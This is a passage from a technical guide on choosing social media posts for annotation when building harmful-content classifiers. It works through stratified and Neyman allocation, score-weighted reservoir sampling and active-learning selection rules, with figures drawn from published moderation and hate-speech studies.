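Those gains came at prevalences of 1.5% to 7%, and they don't automatically carry over to rarer content. If we split the running example into ten equal-sized bands and drew 2,000 posts from each, every post would have the same 1 in 2,500 chance of selection, and the sample would contain about 40 positives, as a random sample of the same size would. The higher-scoring bands therefore have to be smaller or get more labels. In the running example, each band is about a tenth the size of the one below it.

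Adding more strata soon stops helping. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes sampling at YouTube, suggests that each stratum should contain enough positives and negatives, and cites textbook advice to use no more than six or seven strata. Using fewer strata also helps a project that retrains its scoring model, because fewer posts change stratum.

Even a narrow top stratum will usually contain many negatives. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that participants' toxic and benign labels were roughly equal in number for comments that Perspective scored from 0.9 to 1, the highest band. In every lower band, benign labels outnumbered toxic ones.

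### Neyman allocation

Giving each stratum 5,000 labels is convenient but arbitrary. Neyman allocation is the best way to share out the labels if the aim is to estimate how many positives the corpus contains. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

Let stratum *h* contain *N*ₕ posts and receive *n*ₕ labels out of a total of *n*. Count each positive as 1 and each negative as 0, and let *S*ₕ be the standard deviation of those values within the stratum. If a share *p* of the posts is positive, *S*ₕ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)). When each label uses up only a small part of its stratum, the variance of the estimated number of positives is close to

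V = Σ *N*ₕ²*S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ

One more label in stratum *h* reduces V by about *N*ₕ²*S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ². If that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label between them improves the estimate. At the best allocation the reduction is therefore equal everywhere, which means that *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / *n*ₕ is the same in every stratum. The number of labels must be proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation:

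*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ₖ*S*ₖ

where the sum runs over all the strata.

| Stratum | Standard deviation | Posts × standard deviation | Labels | Expected positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom 90% | 0.020 | 900,000 | 12,900 | 5 |
| Next 9% | 0.077 | 348,000 | 5,000 | 30 |
| Next 0.9% | 0.271 | 122,000 | 1,750 | 140 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.485 | 24,300 | 350 | 133 |
| Total | | 1.39 million | 20,000 | 308 |

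Nearly two thirds of the labels go to the bottom 90%, where annotators will find about five positives. This stratum gets so many labels because it is so large that a small error in its estimated rate of harmful posts changes the estimated total by thousands. Posts in the top 0.1% vary far more in whether they are harmful, but that stratum is too small for an error in its rate to affect the total much.

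The formula needs each stratum's standard deviation, which is unknown before labelling. Wei and colleagues recommend estimating it from a labelled pilot sample in each stratum. They add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot, so that a stratum whose pilot contains no positives still gets labels. In their simulation, this method beat an equal split, though with too many strata the pilots used more labels than they saved.

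The imaginary positive inflates the estimated rate when real positives are very rare. Suppose the running example's pilot has 100 labels per stratum and finds 0, 1, 8 and 38 positives. The adjusted rate for the bottom 90% is 1 in 102, or almost 1%, when the true rate is 0.04%. The formula would then assign that stratum about 17,000 labels instead of 12,900. A larger pilot would help, as Wei and colleagues found at low prevalence.

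Without any adjustment, the error is instead an underestimate. Liu warns that a band with no positives in past samples gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula gives it no labels and nobody can discover the mistake. Fitting a smooth curve of positive rate against score avoids this, because the curve extends the pattern from the higher scores to the lower ones.

The standard deviations can also be calculated from the scores themselves, without a pilot. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, a software library that offers Neyman allocation based on how much a model's labels vary within each stratum. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tested allocation from automatic scores on several datasets and found that it can help or harm. On one dataset it reduced the mean squared error by 3% or 7%, depending on the scoring model. In another case, scores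 close to 1 made a stratum appear to have hardly any variation, which cut its quota from 25 labels to five. Overconfident scores are common enough that a small pilot seems worthwhile.

*TS-Neyman* takes a different approach and updates the allocation as the labels arrive, which suits projects that label in rounds.

### Allocations for training and for estimation

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of prevalence, but it yields only 308 positives, which is a small training set. The equal split yields more than seven times as many.

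*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives some theoretical support for including more positives in a training sample. It treats positives and negatives as two strata and works out how to divide the sample between them. If training multiplies the penalty for errors on positives by the ratio of negatives to positives, as many training programs do, the best division no longer depends on how rare positives are. It is half and half if the two classes are equally varied. This is only a rough guide for harmful posts, because nobody can sample by class before labelling, but it suggests that a training sample should have a much larger share of positives than the corpus.

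The next table compares five ways to allocate 20,000 labels. The last column gives the typical error (one standard error) in the estimated total of 100,000 positives, after weighting.

| Allocation | Bottom 90% | Next 9% | Next 0.9% | Top 0.1% | Expected positives | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to size | 18,000 | 1,800 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 15,000 |
| Neyman | 12,900 | 5,000 | 1,750 | 350 | 308 | 9,900 |
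| Average of Neyman and equal | 8,950 | 5,000 | 3,375 | 2,675 | 1,320 | 10,900 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,332 | 13,800 |
| Tilted to the next 0.9% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,345 | 20,900 |

Averaging the Neyman and equal allocations is a good compromise. It yields more than four times as many positives as Neyman allocation, and its typical error is only about a tenth larger. This works because the error changes slowly near the best allocation, while the number of positives rises steadily with every label moved to the highest-scoring group.

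The value of the labels for training depends on which positives they include as well as how many. Under the equal split, 81% of the labelled positives come from the top 0.1%, which contains only 19% of the corpus's positives. The positives in the top 0.1% are the ones that the scoring model already recognises best. The tilted allocation finds about as many positives in total but takes 800 of them from the next 0.9%, twice as many as the equal split. A classifier would probably learn more from these additional positives. However, the tilted allocation gives a worse estimate of prevalence than a random sample would, because it leaves only 2,000 labels for the bottom 90%.

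A project can also draw a separate sample for each purpose. Tonneau and colleagues started from two distinct random collections of 100 million tweets each, one for training and one for evaluation. This let them enrich the training sample without affecting the evaluation. The drawback is that each purpose gets only part of the budget.

The running example keeps the equal split from here on because its main product is a training set. The equal split still estimates prevalence slightly better than a random sample does, and its weights are easy to follow.

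### Strata on two dimensions

A single score can't separate a neutral remark about a minority from an insult to a driver, and a project on hate speech may want to treat the two differently. For this reason, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, stratified on two scores. They wanted to measure speech on an eight-level scale, from support for genocide down to neutral remarks, supportive remarks and counterspeech (replies that oppose hate). They aimed for an equal number of labelled comments at each level.

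The team collected comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube between March and August 2019. On Reddit they took everything from the live stream of the site's combined feed, and on Twitter they used the platform's random stream. On YouTube they searched for videos from near the 300 largest US cities and downloaded all the comments. Comments were eligible if they were mainly in English and had between 4 and 600 characters after links, phone numbers and extra spaces were removed. The team scored 54 million comments in all.

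The team chose comments for a pilot using two ready-made scores, similarity to a dictionary of identity terms and Perspective's score for attacks on identity. Annotators labelled 4,000 comments. The team then trained two scoring models on those labels, one to predict whether a comment refers to an identity group and one to predict how hateful it is, and used the two predictions to define five strata.

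| Stratum | Refers to an identity group | Predicted hate | What the team expected there | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | Any | Irrelevant comments | Reduced |
| 2 | Yes | Low | Counterspeech and supportive remarks | Heavily increased |
| 3 | Yes | Moderate | Neutral remarks | Reduced |
| 4 | Yes | High | Hate of low or moderate intensity | Heavily increased |
| 5 | Yes | Very high | Violent hate | Heavily increased |

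The increase in stratum 2 follows from the scale, which needs supportive comments as much as violent ones. It would be odd in a project that only wanted to find hate, but such a project could still learn from it, because supportive comments mention the same groups as hateful ones and make useful negatives.

Kennedy and colleagues did not filter eligible comments by wording, such as slurs or hashtags, because a classifier might learn the filter instead of the concept. Every eligible comment belonged to a stratum and every stratum got labels, so each had a nonzero chance of selection, and the sample can be weighted to represent the collected comments. Comments over 600 characters had no chance of selection, so the sample can't support claims about them.

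They also set quotas by platform, with 40% of the sample from Reddit, 40% from Twitter and 20% from YouTube. The final sample had about 50,000 comments. In the labelled data, Reddit and YouTube had similar distributions of hate, but Twitter had noticeably fewer comments at the high end. The team suggested that Twitter might already filter hateful tweets, that Perspective might be less accurate on tweets, or that annotators might read them differently. Whatever the cause, a cut-off that works on one platform may yield fewer positives on another, so it's safer to set cut-offs separately for each.

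The second dimension can be something other than a model's score. For the keyword part of their training data, Tonneau and colleagues paired hate words with community names and drew at most four tweets for each pair, which stopped common insults against one group from filling the sample. They also drew 50 random tweets mentioning each community, so that a classifier wouldn't learn to treat the community's name as a sign of hate.

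Dividing the corpus along several dimensions at once quickly increases the number of strata. Four score bands, three platforms and six target groups make 72 strata, with about 278 labels each. Kennedy and colleagues merged all the irrelevant comments into one stratum, which is a sensible way to keep the number down.

### A selection chance that rises smoothly

With strata, the chance of selection changes abruptly at each boundary. In the running example, a post just inside the top 0.1% has a 1 in 10 chance of selection and a post just outside it has a 1 in 90 chance, even if their scores are almost equal. A smooth design avoids this jump by calculating each post's chance from its score.

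Liu derived the best such rule for estimating prevalence, which is to select each post with a probability proportional to the square root of the positive rate *p* at its score. A post at a score where the positive rate is 100 times as high should therefore have ten times the chance of selection. If the project measures views, the chance is also proportional to the post's views. The square-root rule is nearly the same as Neyman allocation, since √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is close to √*p* when *p* is small. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) gives the general form, in which the chance is proportional to the square root of the local variance.

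Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the rule that Pinterest uses every day to measure the share of views that go to forbidden content. Each item gets a selection weight

*w* = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The selection weight is different from the sampling weight. An item with a high selection weight is more likely to enter the sample, so it represents fewer other items and has a lower sampling weight.

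- **ν (nu)** sets how much views matter. At 0 they are ignored, which suits a project that counts posts. At 1, an item with a million views has a million times the weight of an item with one view. At 0.5 it has a thousand times the weight.
- **γ (gamma)** sets how strongly the sample leans towards high scores. At 0 the score has no effect. If ε is negligible, an item scored 0.9 has 3 times the weight of one scored 0.1 when γ is 0.5, 9 times when γ is 1, and 6,561 times when γ is 4.
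- **ε (epsilon)** is a small positive number that keeps every item's weight above zero, including items with a score of zero.

With ν and γ both set to 1, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone, depending on the policy.

Raising γ too far makes the estimates less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Going from γ = 0 to γ = 1 raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the range of the estimates by about 46%. At γ = 4 the share reached 20%, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring violations with very large sampling weights dominated the results. The team advises starting with γ = 0 and γ = 1, running both for a few days, and choosing the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

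The best γ depends on how the model's scores are spread. If scores are calibrated and the project counts posts, Liu's rule corresponds to γ = 0.5. At γ = 1, calibrated scores would give an estimate no more precise than a random sample's, but the sample would contain far more positives. In the running example, it would contain about 2,050 if each post's score equals its stratum's positive rate. Pinterest's simulation did better at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 because its scores weren't calibrated, with even harmless items averaging 0.2.

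A very small ε can be almost useless. In the running example, take γ = 1, ν = 0 and calibrated scores, so that the selection weights add up to about 100,000. With ε at one in a million, a post scored zero has a 1 in 5 million chance of selection. If it were selected and labelled positive, it would count as 5 million positives. Liu suggests setting a more reliable floor by drawing a fixed share of the sample at random and the rest by score. If 20% of the 20,000 labels go to random posts, every post has at least about a 1 in 12,500 chance of selection, and no selected post can count as more than about 12,500 posts. Liu puts the useful range for the random share at 10–50%.

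Strata are probably the better choice for most annotation projects because they are easier to explain and fix the number of labels at each level. The smooth rule makes more sense when view counts vary enormously or when the sampling has to run every day.

### Drawing the sample in one pass

Drawing at random within a stratum is easy once the scores are in a file. A smooth design over a live stream of posts is harder, because nobody knows the total weight until the stream ends. Weighted reservoir sampling solves this in one pass. Efraimidis (2010), in *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*, sets out the method, and Pinterest uses a version of it. To draw *m* posts:

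1. For each post, draw a random number *U* between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the post's key, −ln(*U*) / *w*, where *w* is its selection weight.
3. Keep the *m* posts with the smallest keys so far, and discard the rest.
4. At the end of the stream, save those *m* posts and the largest key among them, called τ (tau).

A high weight makes a small key likely but not certain. A post with weight 0.9 that draws 0.3 gets a key of 1.34. A post with weight 0.01 that draws 0.99 gets a key of 1.01, so it ranks ahead of the first post.

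The program holds only *m* posts in memory and makes a single comparison for most posts. If it draws 20,000 posts from 50 million, and the posts arrive in a random order unrelated to their weights, only about 176,000 would ever enter the reservoir. If the corpus is spread over many machines, each can keep its own 20,000 smallest keys, and a final step merges the lists. *Communication-Efficient (Weighted) Reservoir Sampling from Fully Distributed Data Streams* (2019) studies ways to do this with less traffic between machines.

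The original version of the method calculates *U*^(1/*w*) and keeps the largest values. It selects the same posts in theory, but *Weighted Sampling Without Replacement from Data Streams* (2015) points out that it needs very precise arithmetic. With a weight of 0.0005 and a draw of 0.5, the key is 0.5 to the power of 2,000, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Many low-weight posts would then tie at zero, which using the logarithm avoids.

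The inclusion probabilities aren't exactly proportional to the selection weights. Efraimidis gives the example of drawing two items from four with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 2. Exact proportionality would give the item with weight 2 a chance of 0.8 and the others 0.4 each, but the method gives 0.7 and 0.433. In large samples, 1 − e^(−*w*τ), calculated using the saved threshold, is a good approximation. When the sample is a tiny part of the corpus and no post has a very large weight, this is close to *m* × *w* / Σ*w*. Dobi and colleagues print the approximation without the sample size *m*, which gives the chance for a single draw. Using their version for a sample of 20,000 makes the sampling weights 20,000 times too large.

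If a very popular post has more than 1/*m* of the total weight, a selection probability proportional to its weight would exceed 1. A related algorithm that Efraimidis describes always selects such posts and draws the rest as usual.

If the total weight is known in advance, a project can select each post independently with its intended probability. The inclusion probabilities are then exact, but the sample size varies, typically by about 140 posts either way for an expected 20,000. GLIDE stops when the money runs out, which is risky because the posts it hasn't reached get an inclusion probability of zero. If the file is in date order, those are the newest posts, so the researcher should shuffle it first.

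### Duplicates, prolific authors, ties and missing scores

Copies of the same text get the same score, so they fall in the same stratum. If a hateful message accounts for 5,000 of the 50,000 posts in the top 0.1%, a sample of 5,000 posts from that stratum will contain about 500 copies of it. To avoid this, the researcher can remove the copies before setting the cut-offs, sample from the distinct texts, and multiply each text's sampling weight by its number of copies. Near-copies that differ only in a link or username are also worth merging, as long as the difference can't affect the label.

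A handful of prolific authors can write most of the hate in a dataset, so researchers should cap the number of posts from each author. They should apply the cap before drawing the sample, so that each post's chance of selection remains easy to calculate. If one author has 1,000 posts in the top 0.1% and the cap is five, the researcher keeps five at random, which gives each post a 1 in 200 chance of being kept. If capping every author shrinks the stratum from 50,000 posts to 40,000, drawing 5,000 gives each remaining post a 1 in 8 chance. Each of the prolific author's posts therefore has an overall chance of 1 in 1,600, so one that is drawn represents 1,600 posts, while a drawn post by an author below the cap represents eight.

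Ties are common when a language model gives scores in round numbers. If 30,000 posts score above 0.95 and another 90,000 score exactly 0.95, score alone can't identify the top 50,000. Liu's principle is that posts with equal scores should have equal chances of selection, apart from differences in views. The cleanest solution is to move the cut-off to the edge of the tie, making a top stratum of 30,000 or 120,000 posts. Stored random numbers can also break the tie, but file order shouldn't be used, because a file sorted by date would put only the oldest of the tied posts in the top stratum.

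Posts without a score must be given one or put in their own stratum, or their inclusion probability is zero. Pinterest gives them the day's median score, so new content can still be sampled. In the running example, the median would put them in the bottom 90%, with a 1 in 9,000 chance of selection. That's reasonable if the scores are missing by accident, but not if a hosted model's filter refused to process the posts because they were too offensive. A separate stratum is safer. With 200,000 unscored posts, 500 labels would give each post a 1 in 400 chance of selection and would show whether harmful posts are more common among them.

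## Selecting again after each round of labels

The strata in the running example depend on scores that the researcher fixed before anybody labelled a post. Once annotators have labelled a few thousand posts, those labels can train a better scoring model, and the better model can pick the next posts. Active learning repeats this in a loop:

1. Annotators label a starting set that contains at least some positives.
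2. The researcher trains a classifier on all the labels collected so far.
3. The classifier scores the unlabelled posts.
4. The researcher uses a selection rule to choose the next batch, and annotators label it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the money runs out or another round no longer seems worth paying for.

The first difficulty is building the starting set. Finding positives by random sampling would mean labelling too many posts, so researchers use keywords or an existing model, which skews the set in ways that are hard to predict. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example of news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to search for, and coverage that uses the more precise term "birth control" leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives. A classifier trained on those articles may give low scores to other coverage of contraception,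 and a selection rule that relies on its scores may then never choose that coverage for labelling.

### What each selection rule finds

Certainty sampling selects the posts with the highest scores. It starts finding positives in the first round, but they tend to resemble the ones that annotators have already labelled.

Uncertainty sampling takes the posts with scores nearest 0.5, because a label should teach the classifier most where it is least sure.

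Discriminative active learning selects the posts least like those already labelled. The researcher trains a second classifier to tell labelled posts from unlabelled ones, whether or not they are harmful, and chooses the posts it most confidently identifies as unlabelled.

Uncertainty sampling can select the wrong posts when positives are rare. If the classifier was trained on a half-positive set, its scores, like Perspective's, are far too high for the corpus. Even if they are exactly right for the training set's mix, only 0.2% of the posts scored 0.5 in the running example are positive, the same as in a random sample. Posts with an even chance of being positive score about 0.998. Calibrating the scores to the corpus before applying uncertainty sampling fixes this.

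In *Multilingual Detection of Personal Employment Status on Twitter*, Tonneau, Adjodah and colleagues (2022) searched for tweets in which people disclosed that they had lost a job, found one or were looking for one. Only about one tweet in 10,000 did so, which made the search harder than most searches for hate speech. They started with a few thousand keyword matches per language, then chose 100 tweets per category to label in each round from a pool of 100 million. Uncertainty sampling with raw scores returned mostly negatives, and average precision sometimes fell by more than 25% from one round to the next. Results were steadier with calibrated scores.

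Certainty sampling had the opposite problem, with some rounds consisting mostly of small variations on "I need a job". The team also tested a mixed rule of its own, which took half of each batch from the 10,000 highest-scoring tweets and half from tweets containing word patterns unusually common among those 10,000. The second half revealed words missing from the original keyword list, such as "quit" and "career".

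No rule was best for every category, but all of them beat labelling more keyword matches in every category except tweets advertising jobs, which were easy to detect from the start. For English tweets by unemployed people, one round of the mixed rule raised average precision from 14% to 83%.

In *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) propose another compromise, for image search. Their rule first takes the items that score just above 0.5, then works up towards the most confident positives, and only then turns to items below 0.5. To measure variety, they divided each class into 32 clusters of similar images and counted how many clusters the search had reached after 25 rounds of ten labels. On one collection the new rule reached 95% of the clusters, compared with 90% for plain uncertainty sampling and 88% for certainty sampling. On a harder collection of plant photographs,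 the new rule and uncertainty sampling both reached 68%, and certainty sampling reached 63%. Nobody in these studies tried the rule on text, and it needs calibrated scores to work as intended.

### OpenAI's three streams

OpenAI's moderation team combined several rules. In the pipeline that Markov and colleagues described in 2022, the latest moderation model scored a large random selection of user traffic, and three streams then supplied texts for labelling:

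- **Random:** texts chosen without regard to score, so that part of the training data kept the proportions of real traffic.
- **Above a threshold:** random texts from those with a high score in a category such as self-harm or violence.
- **Uncertain:** texts with a score closest to 0.5 in a category.

The team merged the streams and reweighted the texts by metadata to make the selection more varied, though the paper doesn't specify which metadata. Each group's weight was proportional to the square root of its number of texts. If one source supplied 10,000 texts and another 100, the larger source would presumably get ten times as many labels, rather than the hundred times as many it would get under proportional selection. The team also changed the mix of streams over time, depending on which categories most needed examples.

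To test the pipeline, the team started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran three rounds. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, and the team chose about 2,000 for labelling. They repeated the procedure with random selection.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
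| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Any category | 3.4% | about 40% | about 12 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 22×" more undesired texts comes from the row for threatening hate, and it is imprecise because random selection found so few of these texts. If the percentages cover all three rounds, each method labelled about 6,000 texts, and random selection found about two threatening texts while active learning found about 40. One more threatening text in the random sample would lower the ratio to about 13, and one fewer would raise it to about 40. The ratios for sexual content and violence are more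 reliable because they are based on larger counts.

Markov and colleagues also report that active learning improved performance on rare categories by up to ten times. Their evidence is a chart of the area under the precision-recall curve (nearly the same as average precision) after each round, measured on a validation set of about 5,500 texts from real traffic. All the categories improved more with active learning than with random selection. Because the area cannot exceed 1, a tenfold gain is possible only for a category that starts at 0.1 or lower, so "up to 10×" probably describes a category that the first model could hardly detect.

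The experiment tested the three streams together, so it can't show which of them contributed most. The team didn't try selecting for diversity, which it considered too computationally demanding.

### Model rounds against keyword strata in Nigeria

The Nigerian hate speech study by Tonneau and colleagues allows a more direct comparison between selection by model and by keyword. The team trained a classifier on its keyword sample of 1,607 tweets and used it to score 100 million others. Annotators labelled 100 tweets from the top 10% by score. The team added these to the training data and repeated the process, for 25 rounds in total. At least two of the three annotators agreed on a label for 2,405 of the resulting 2,500 tweets.

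| Measure | Keyword strata | 25 model rounds | Random sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets labelled | 1,607 | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| Share hateful | 31–33% | 25% | 0.16% |
| Hateful tweets without a seed keyword | 7.5% | 72.5% | 93.8% |
| Average distance between hateful tweets | 0.139 | 0.152 | 0.172 |

(The paper gives the hateful share of the keyword sample as 33% in one place and 31% in another.)

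Yield was a few percentage points lower in the model rounds, but the wording of the hateful tweets varied much more. The last row uses embeddings to measure how far apart the hateful tweets are in meaning. On that measure, the model rounds closed only about 40% of the gap between the keyword sample and the random one. The classifier was no longer limited to the keyword list, but it still favoured hate similar to its training examples.

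The yield doesn't match the description of the sampling. At a prevalence of 0.16%, 100 million tweets contain about 160,000 hateful ones. Even if all of them scored in the top 10%, they would make up only 1.6% of that group, so an even draw from it could not have been 25% hateful. The team must have drawn from a much smaller group or favoured the highest scores within the top 10%. The employment study, which has the same lead author, drew from the top 10,000 tweets, and a similar cut-off would explain the yield much better. Anyone copying the method should therefore draw from a much smaller group than the top 10%. In the running example, an even draw from the top 10% would also be about 1.6% positive.

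The team tested whether the extra variety helped by training several models on each kind of data, after cutting both sets to the same size and the same share of hateful tweets. The models trained on the active learning data had significantly higher average precision on the random test sample. The gain was largest for models with no previous training on African text. The narrow keyword data reduced performance less for a model already trained on billions of Nigerian tweets, presumably because it had seen a wide range of local wording.

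This is good evidence for using a model after a small keyword sample, because the comparison holds the number of labels and the class balance fixed. Its one weakness is that the random test sample contains only 49 hateful tweets.

### When the starting set leaves out a kind of hate

Average precision can rise while a classifier still misses an entire kind of harmful post. Silcock and Löwe designed an experiment to detect this, using the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the set of social media comments that Kennedy and colleagues selected on two scores. The positives were comments containing hate speech against a religious group, which made up 1.34% of the 31,587 training comments.

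The starting set had 50 hateful comments against Muslims and 50 random negatives, with no hate against Jews, Christians, Hindus or any other religious group. Each selection rule then chose 100 comments a round for ten rounds, which brought the total to 1,100 labels. Silcock and Löwe repeated every configuration 25 times with different random seeds and measured how much of the hate against the missing groups the final classifier found in a separate test set.

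A parallel experiment used AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The positives were articles on world news or sport, cut down to 1% of the collection, and the starting set contained only world news.

The table also gives F1, a single figure that combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Rule | What it selects | Recall: hate against omitted religions | Recall: hate against Muslims | F1: hate | Recall: sport (omitted) | F1: news |
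| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any document | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | Scores nearest 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
| BALD | Documents on which randomly altered copies of the classifier disagree | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.68 |
| Core-Set | Documents farthest from any labelled one | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.69 |
| BADGE | A varied set of uncertain documents | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 0.71 |
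| Contrastive | Documents that resemble labelled ones but get different predictions | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.70 |
| Discriminative | Documents least like the labelled set | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |
| Discriminative, balanced (v1) | The same, with half the batch from predicted positives | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.67 |
| Discriminative, balanced (v2) | The same, after cutting predicted positives and negatives to equal numbers | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.72 |

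On the hate speech data, discriminative selection found 55% of the omitted hate, significantly more than any other rule, and its F1 was not significantly below the best. Random selection found 17%, and uncertainty sampling (least confidence) found 2%. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every rule. Discriminative selection had an F1 of 0.16 and an overall recall of 54%, which implies a precision of roughly 0.1, so about nine in ten of the comments it flagged were not hate speech.

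Silcock and Löwe attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to the classifier's misplaced confidence. A classifier trained only on hate against Muslims may give a hateful comment about Jews a score close to 0. Uncertainty sampling selects comments with scores near 0.5, so it misses this one, and the hateful comments it adds to the labelled set are mostly of the kind already covered. Discriminative selection does not use the scores. It is more likely to choose hate against Jews because those comments differ from everything in the labelled set. Over ten rounds, discriminative selection found 101 hateful comments, of which 94 were against omitted religions. Uncertainty sampling found 69, of which 39%, or about 27, were against omitted religions.

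But that can't be the whole explanation. A random selection of 1,000 comments would contain only about eight hateful ones against the omitted religions. Uncertainty sampling found more than three times as many, yet its classifier recognised far less of that hate in the test set. It also found only 10% of the hate against Muslims, despite having plenty of examples, and only 5% of all positives when the starting set covered every religion. That classifier flagged hardly anything. Perhaps the many borderline negatives in its training data made it too cautious, in which case a lower cut-off would recover some of the missing recall. Average precision would help settle this, since it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

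On the news articles, the starting set hardly mattered. Every active learning rule found 86–91% of the sports articles, and uncertainty sampling had the highest F1. Discriminative selection found as many sports articles as the other active learning rules but had the lowest F1 among them, because it selected only 83 positives compared with 219 for uncertainty sampling. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the rules do equally well when the topic is easy to separate. About 50–60% of the news articles that the classifier predicted to be positive were about sport, so a few sports articles were enough for it to learn to recognise the rest. For the hate speech, about 10% of the predicted positives were correct.

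A project on harmful posts will usually look more like the hate speech experiment. Still, there are reasons not to rely on the 55% figure:

- The hate speech corpus was itself an enriched sample. Kennedy and colleagues had deliberately reduced the share of irrelevant comments and increased the share of hateful ones, so a comment unlike the labelled set had a fair chance of being hateful in some way. In a raw corpus of 50 million posts, the posts least like the labelled set might be recipes, football scores or adverts.
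- A comment counted as positive only if every annotator agreed that it targeted a religion and its average hate score exceeded 1. Comments that narrowly missed either condition counted as negatives, which probably lowered the precision of all the rules.
- The test set had 63 hateful comments against omitted religions, and 45 of those were against Jews or Christians. The results say little about hate against Hindus (three comments) or Mormons (one).
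- A real keyword search would rarely produce a starting set that covers one group and completely omits all the others.
- Silcock and Löwe used one small English-language classifier and one budget, and they chose the number of training passes using the test sets. They did that tuning with random selection only, so it shouldn't have favoured any of the active learning rules.

The image search experiments by Zaher and colleagues produced the opposite ranking. After 25 rounds on a collection where the average class made up 1% of the images, discriminative selection had reached 10% of the clusters in the wanted class, slightly less than random selection (11%) and far less than uncertainty sampling (90%). Discriminative selection kept returning images of other things because almost everything in the collection was unlabelled and irrelevant.

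The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but how they represented the data seems likely to matter. Silcock and Löwe compared documents using the internal representation of a classifier they had just trained to detect the positives, while Zaher and colleagues used general-purpose image descriptions that never changed. A representation trained on hate speech should emphasise features related to hate, so the documents that stand out in it are more likely to be relevant. This would also explain why discriminative selection found eight times as many positives as random selection in the news collection, which wasn't full of near misses.

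For a raw corpus, a sensible compromise is to apply discriminative selection only to posts that already score fairly high, such as the top 10%. In the running example, this group contains 82% of the positives, which are eight times as common there as in the whole corpus. None of these studies tested this approach. Results from the two balanced variants suggest that the group should be wide, because tying the selection more closely to the classifier's own predictions brought back some of the bias.

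### Why uncertainty sampling looked better in earlier work

Before these results, uncertainty sampling had worked well on abusive language. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) built pools of 20,000 posts from two labelled datasets, one of personal attacks on Wikipedia and one of the tweets collected by Founta and colleagues. Abusive posts made up 50%, 10% or 5% of each pool. They hid the labels and revealed each one when the selection rule picked that post. They started with 20 posts chosen with the help of keywords, then added posts in batches of 50.

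A small language model trained on 170 to 300 labels reached 90% of the performance of the same model trained on all 20,000. Uncertainty sampling beat random selection in every pool. On the Wikipedia comments, it reached the 90% level with 150 fewer labels than random selection when 10% of the pool was abusive, and with 100 fewer when 5% was. With up to 2,000 labels from the 5% pool, it outperformed training on all 20,000 labels (0.855 against 0.807), apparently because it steadily brought the labelled set closer to an even balance of abusive and harmless posts.

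Those scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for abusive posts and the F1 for harmless ones. A high F1 for harmless posts is easy to get when abuse is rare, so at 5% abuse, a model that calls every post harmless still has a macro-F1 of about 0.49. The 90% target was 0.73, which corresponds to an F1 of roughly 0.5 for abusive posts. That is impressive for 220 labels but far from good enough for a finished classifier.

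Kirk and colleagues note that both datasets were sampled non-randomly and contain mostly explicit abuse, which is easier to learn from a few examples. Even in their rarest setting, abuse was 25 times as prevalent as in the running example. They also measured abuse as a single class, so their results can't show whether some kinds were missed. These conditions make their task more like the news experiment, where uncertainty sampling also did well, than like the search for religious hate.

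### Starting from a large model's knowledge

A large language model can recognise some hate speech before anyone labels a post, so it might help a small classifier find kinds of hateful post that its starting set lacks. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two models. For each item, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If one model gives a post a 0.9 chance of being hateful and the other gives it 0.4, the products are 0.36 for hateful and 0.06 for harmless, so the combined probability that the post is hateful is 0.86.

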